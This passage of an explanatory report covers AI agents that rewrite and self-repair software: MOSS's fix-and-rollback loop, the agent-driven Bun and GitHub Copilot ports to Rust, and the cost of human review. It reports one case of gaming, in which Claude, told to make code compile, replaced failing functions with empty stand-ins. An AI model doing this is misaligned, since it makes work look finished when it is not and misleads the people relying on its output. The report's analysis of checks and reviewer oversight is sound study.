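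MOSS collects failures by scanning recent conversations and recording users' complaints. An external coding agent then diagnoses the failures, plans a fix and writes it, with a separate review of the plan and the code. MOSS builds the new version and replays the failed tasks several times in isolated copies, and a model grades the answers. If the grades improve enough, MOSS notifies the user and installs the new version only if they approve.

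After a new version is installed, MOSS runs health checks every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three in a row pass, MOSS confirms the new version. Otherwise, it restores the last one that worked. The checks test whether the program is running and responding, so they can catch a version that crashes at startup but not one that gives worse answers.

Rollback also can't undo everything a faulty version has done. MOSS carries the user's conversations and stored notes from one version to the next, so any damage to them would remain. A company that restored its old invoice tool would not get back a payment the new one had sent.

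The published test of MOSS covers only two office tasks, each in Chinese and English. One task was to find support tickets that had missed their deadlines, and the other was to trace failed restocking jobs to their causes. After one round of changes, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the English restocking task averaged above the pass mark of 0.75, at 0.90. The same task in Chinese reached 0.46.

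Cai and colleagues used the same four tasks to design the fix and to score it, and the test approved the change automatically. The result shows that MOSS can repair failures it has studied, but not how it performs on new tasks or how well users judge its proposals.

The test also left out tasks the agent could already do. The fix added 177 lines of code, including a rule that stops the agent from combining several lookups in one command. Other tasks may depend on such commands. Cai and colleagues later designed their two-gate rule to address this risk.

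### Porting Bun with its old tests

Software engineers have long considered it a mistake to rewrite a large program from scratch. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, argues that AI has changed the economics and lists recent rewrites at five companies. The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot software are useful evidence on how to check such work, because each team had an old program to compare with the new one. People directed both projects, so neither shows an agent evolving by itself.

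Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its 535,496 lines of code were in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and the team kept finding crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler catches many such errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he ported Bun to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Using the models cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

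Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the team could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. The Linux run had 60,624 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he made sure that the tests were really running.

At least two other copies of Claude had already reviewed each change to the code. They were told to look for faults and did not see the writer's reasoning. In one case, they found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

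Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. For example, when he told Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped.

### Regressions the tests missed

By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions in the new version. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to an internal list inside an assertion, a check that programmers use to catch mistakes. In Zig the line always ran, but Rust leaves assertions of that type out of the version built for users. As a result, some web pages stopped updating properly during development, although the fault did not appear in the programmers' own test builds.

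Another regression came from a temporary number that Claude had left in the code, which reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. The port had passed the whole test suite, so evidently no test came close to that limit. The lower limit also exposed an indexing error that Claude had copied from the Zig version, a kind of error that comparing a port with the original can miss.

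Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, though it includes only those people had found. Many people were already using the new version, which Anthropic's Claude Code had run on since 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison confirmed that Claude Code was using it by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy.

Lockwood (2026) is more sceptical in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* He points out that by 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a numbered release. Over the previous 18 days, the number of open pull requests (proposed changes not yet merged into the main program) from Bun's AI account had grown from 1,277 to 2,475. These figures may mean that agents were proposing changes faster than the team could deal with them, but they do not show that the Rust code is faulty.

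### GitHub's gradual port

GitHub took a more gradual approach with the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agents. It moved the runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, believes a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, agents wrote most of the code for about $120,000, while Toub led the work and his colleagues reviewed it.

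InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team combined automated tests with human review and kept releasing new versions during the rewrite. An interface between Rust and the original language let old and new parts run together. This lets a team test each new part inside a working program and leaves less code to search when something breaks.

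The individual steps were still large. The port took 128 pull requests, which added more than 6,000 lines each on average if they contained all the new code. Jovanović notes that no human read all of the Rust code.

The team used Copilot to port Copilot's own runtime, so an agent helped rewrite the software it runs on. But people chose the goal and decided when the work was finished.

### The cost of human review

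Agents can now produce changes much faster than people can read them. Brekelmans (2026), in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, reports that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests on 21 October. If they had split these equally and read every one, each engineer would have had less than four minutes per change in an eight-hour day. Instead, automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, and the engineers focused on riskier changes and those on which the checks or reviewers disagreed. This saves time, but a dangerous change that looks routine can get through.

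A team can also judge changes after merging them, by how many it later reverts. If developers used AI to merge twice as many changes and the share reverted stayed the same, that would be some evidence that the extra changes are no worse than the earlier ones, but the team would also be reverting twice as many.

Reversions are also a weak measure of correctness. A team reverts a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of fixing it. Bun's team repaired the 19 known regressions in its port instead of reverting it, so a count of reverted ports would miss all 19. Other faults go unnoticed because the output looks plausible, and a team may revert correct code for unrelated reasons. Experts could get a better estimate of the error rate by examining a random sample of merged changes in depth.

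Amazon's shadow runs make better use of reviewers' time. If each alarm has one right answer, two agents with error rates of 2.8% and 1.8% can disagree on at most 4.6% of alarms, or 69 out of 1,500. Reviewers can examine the disagreements closely and skip the rest, though they will miss any error that both agents make. Shadow runs also can't check a tool built for a new job, because there is no current version to compare it with.
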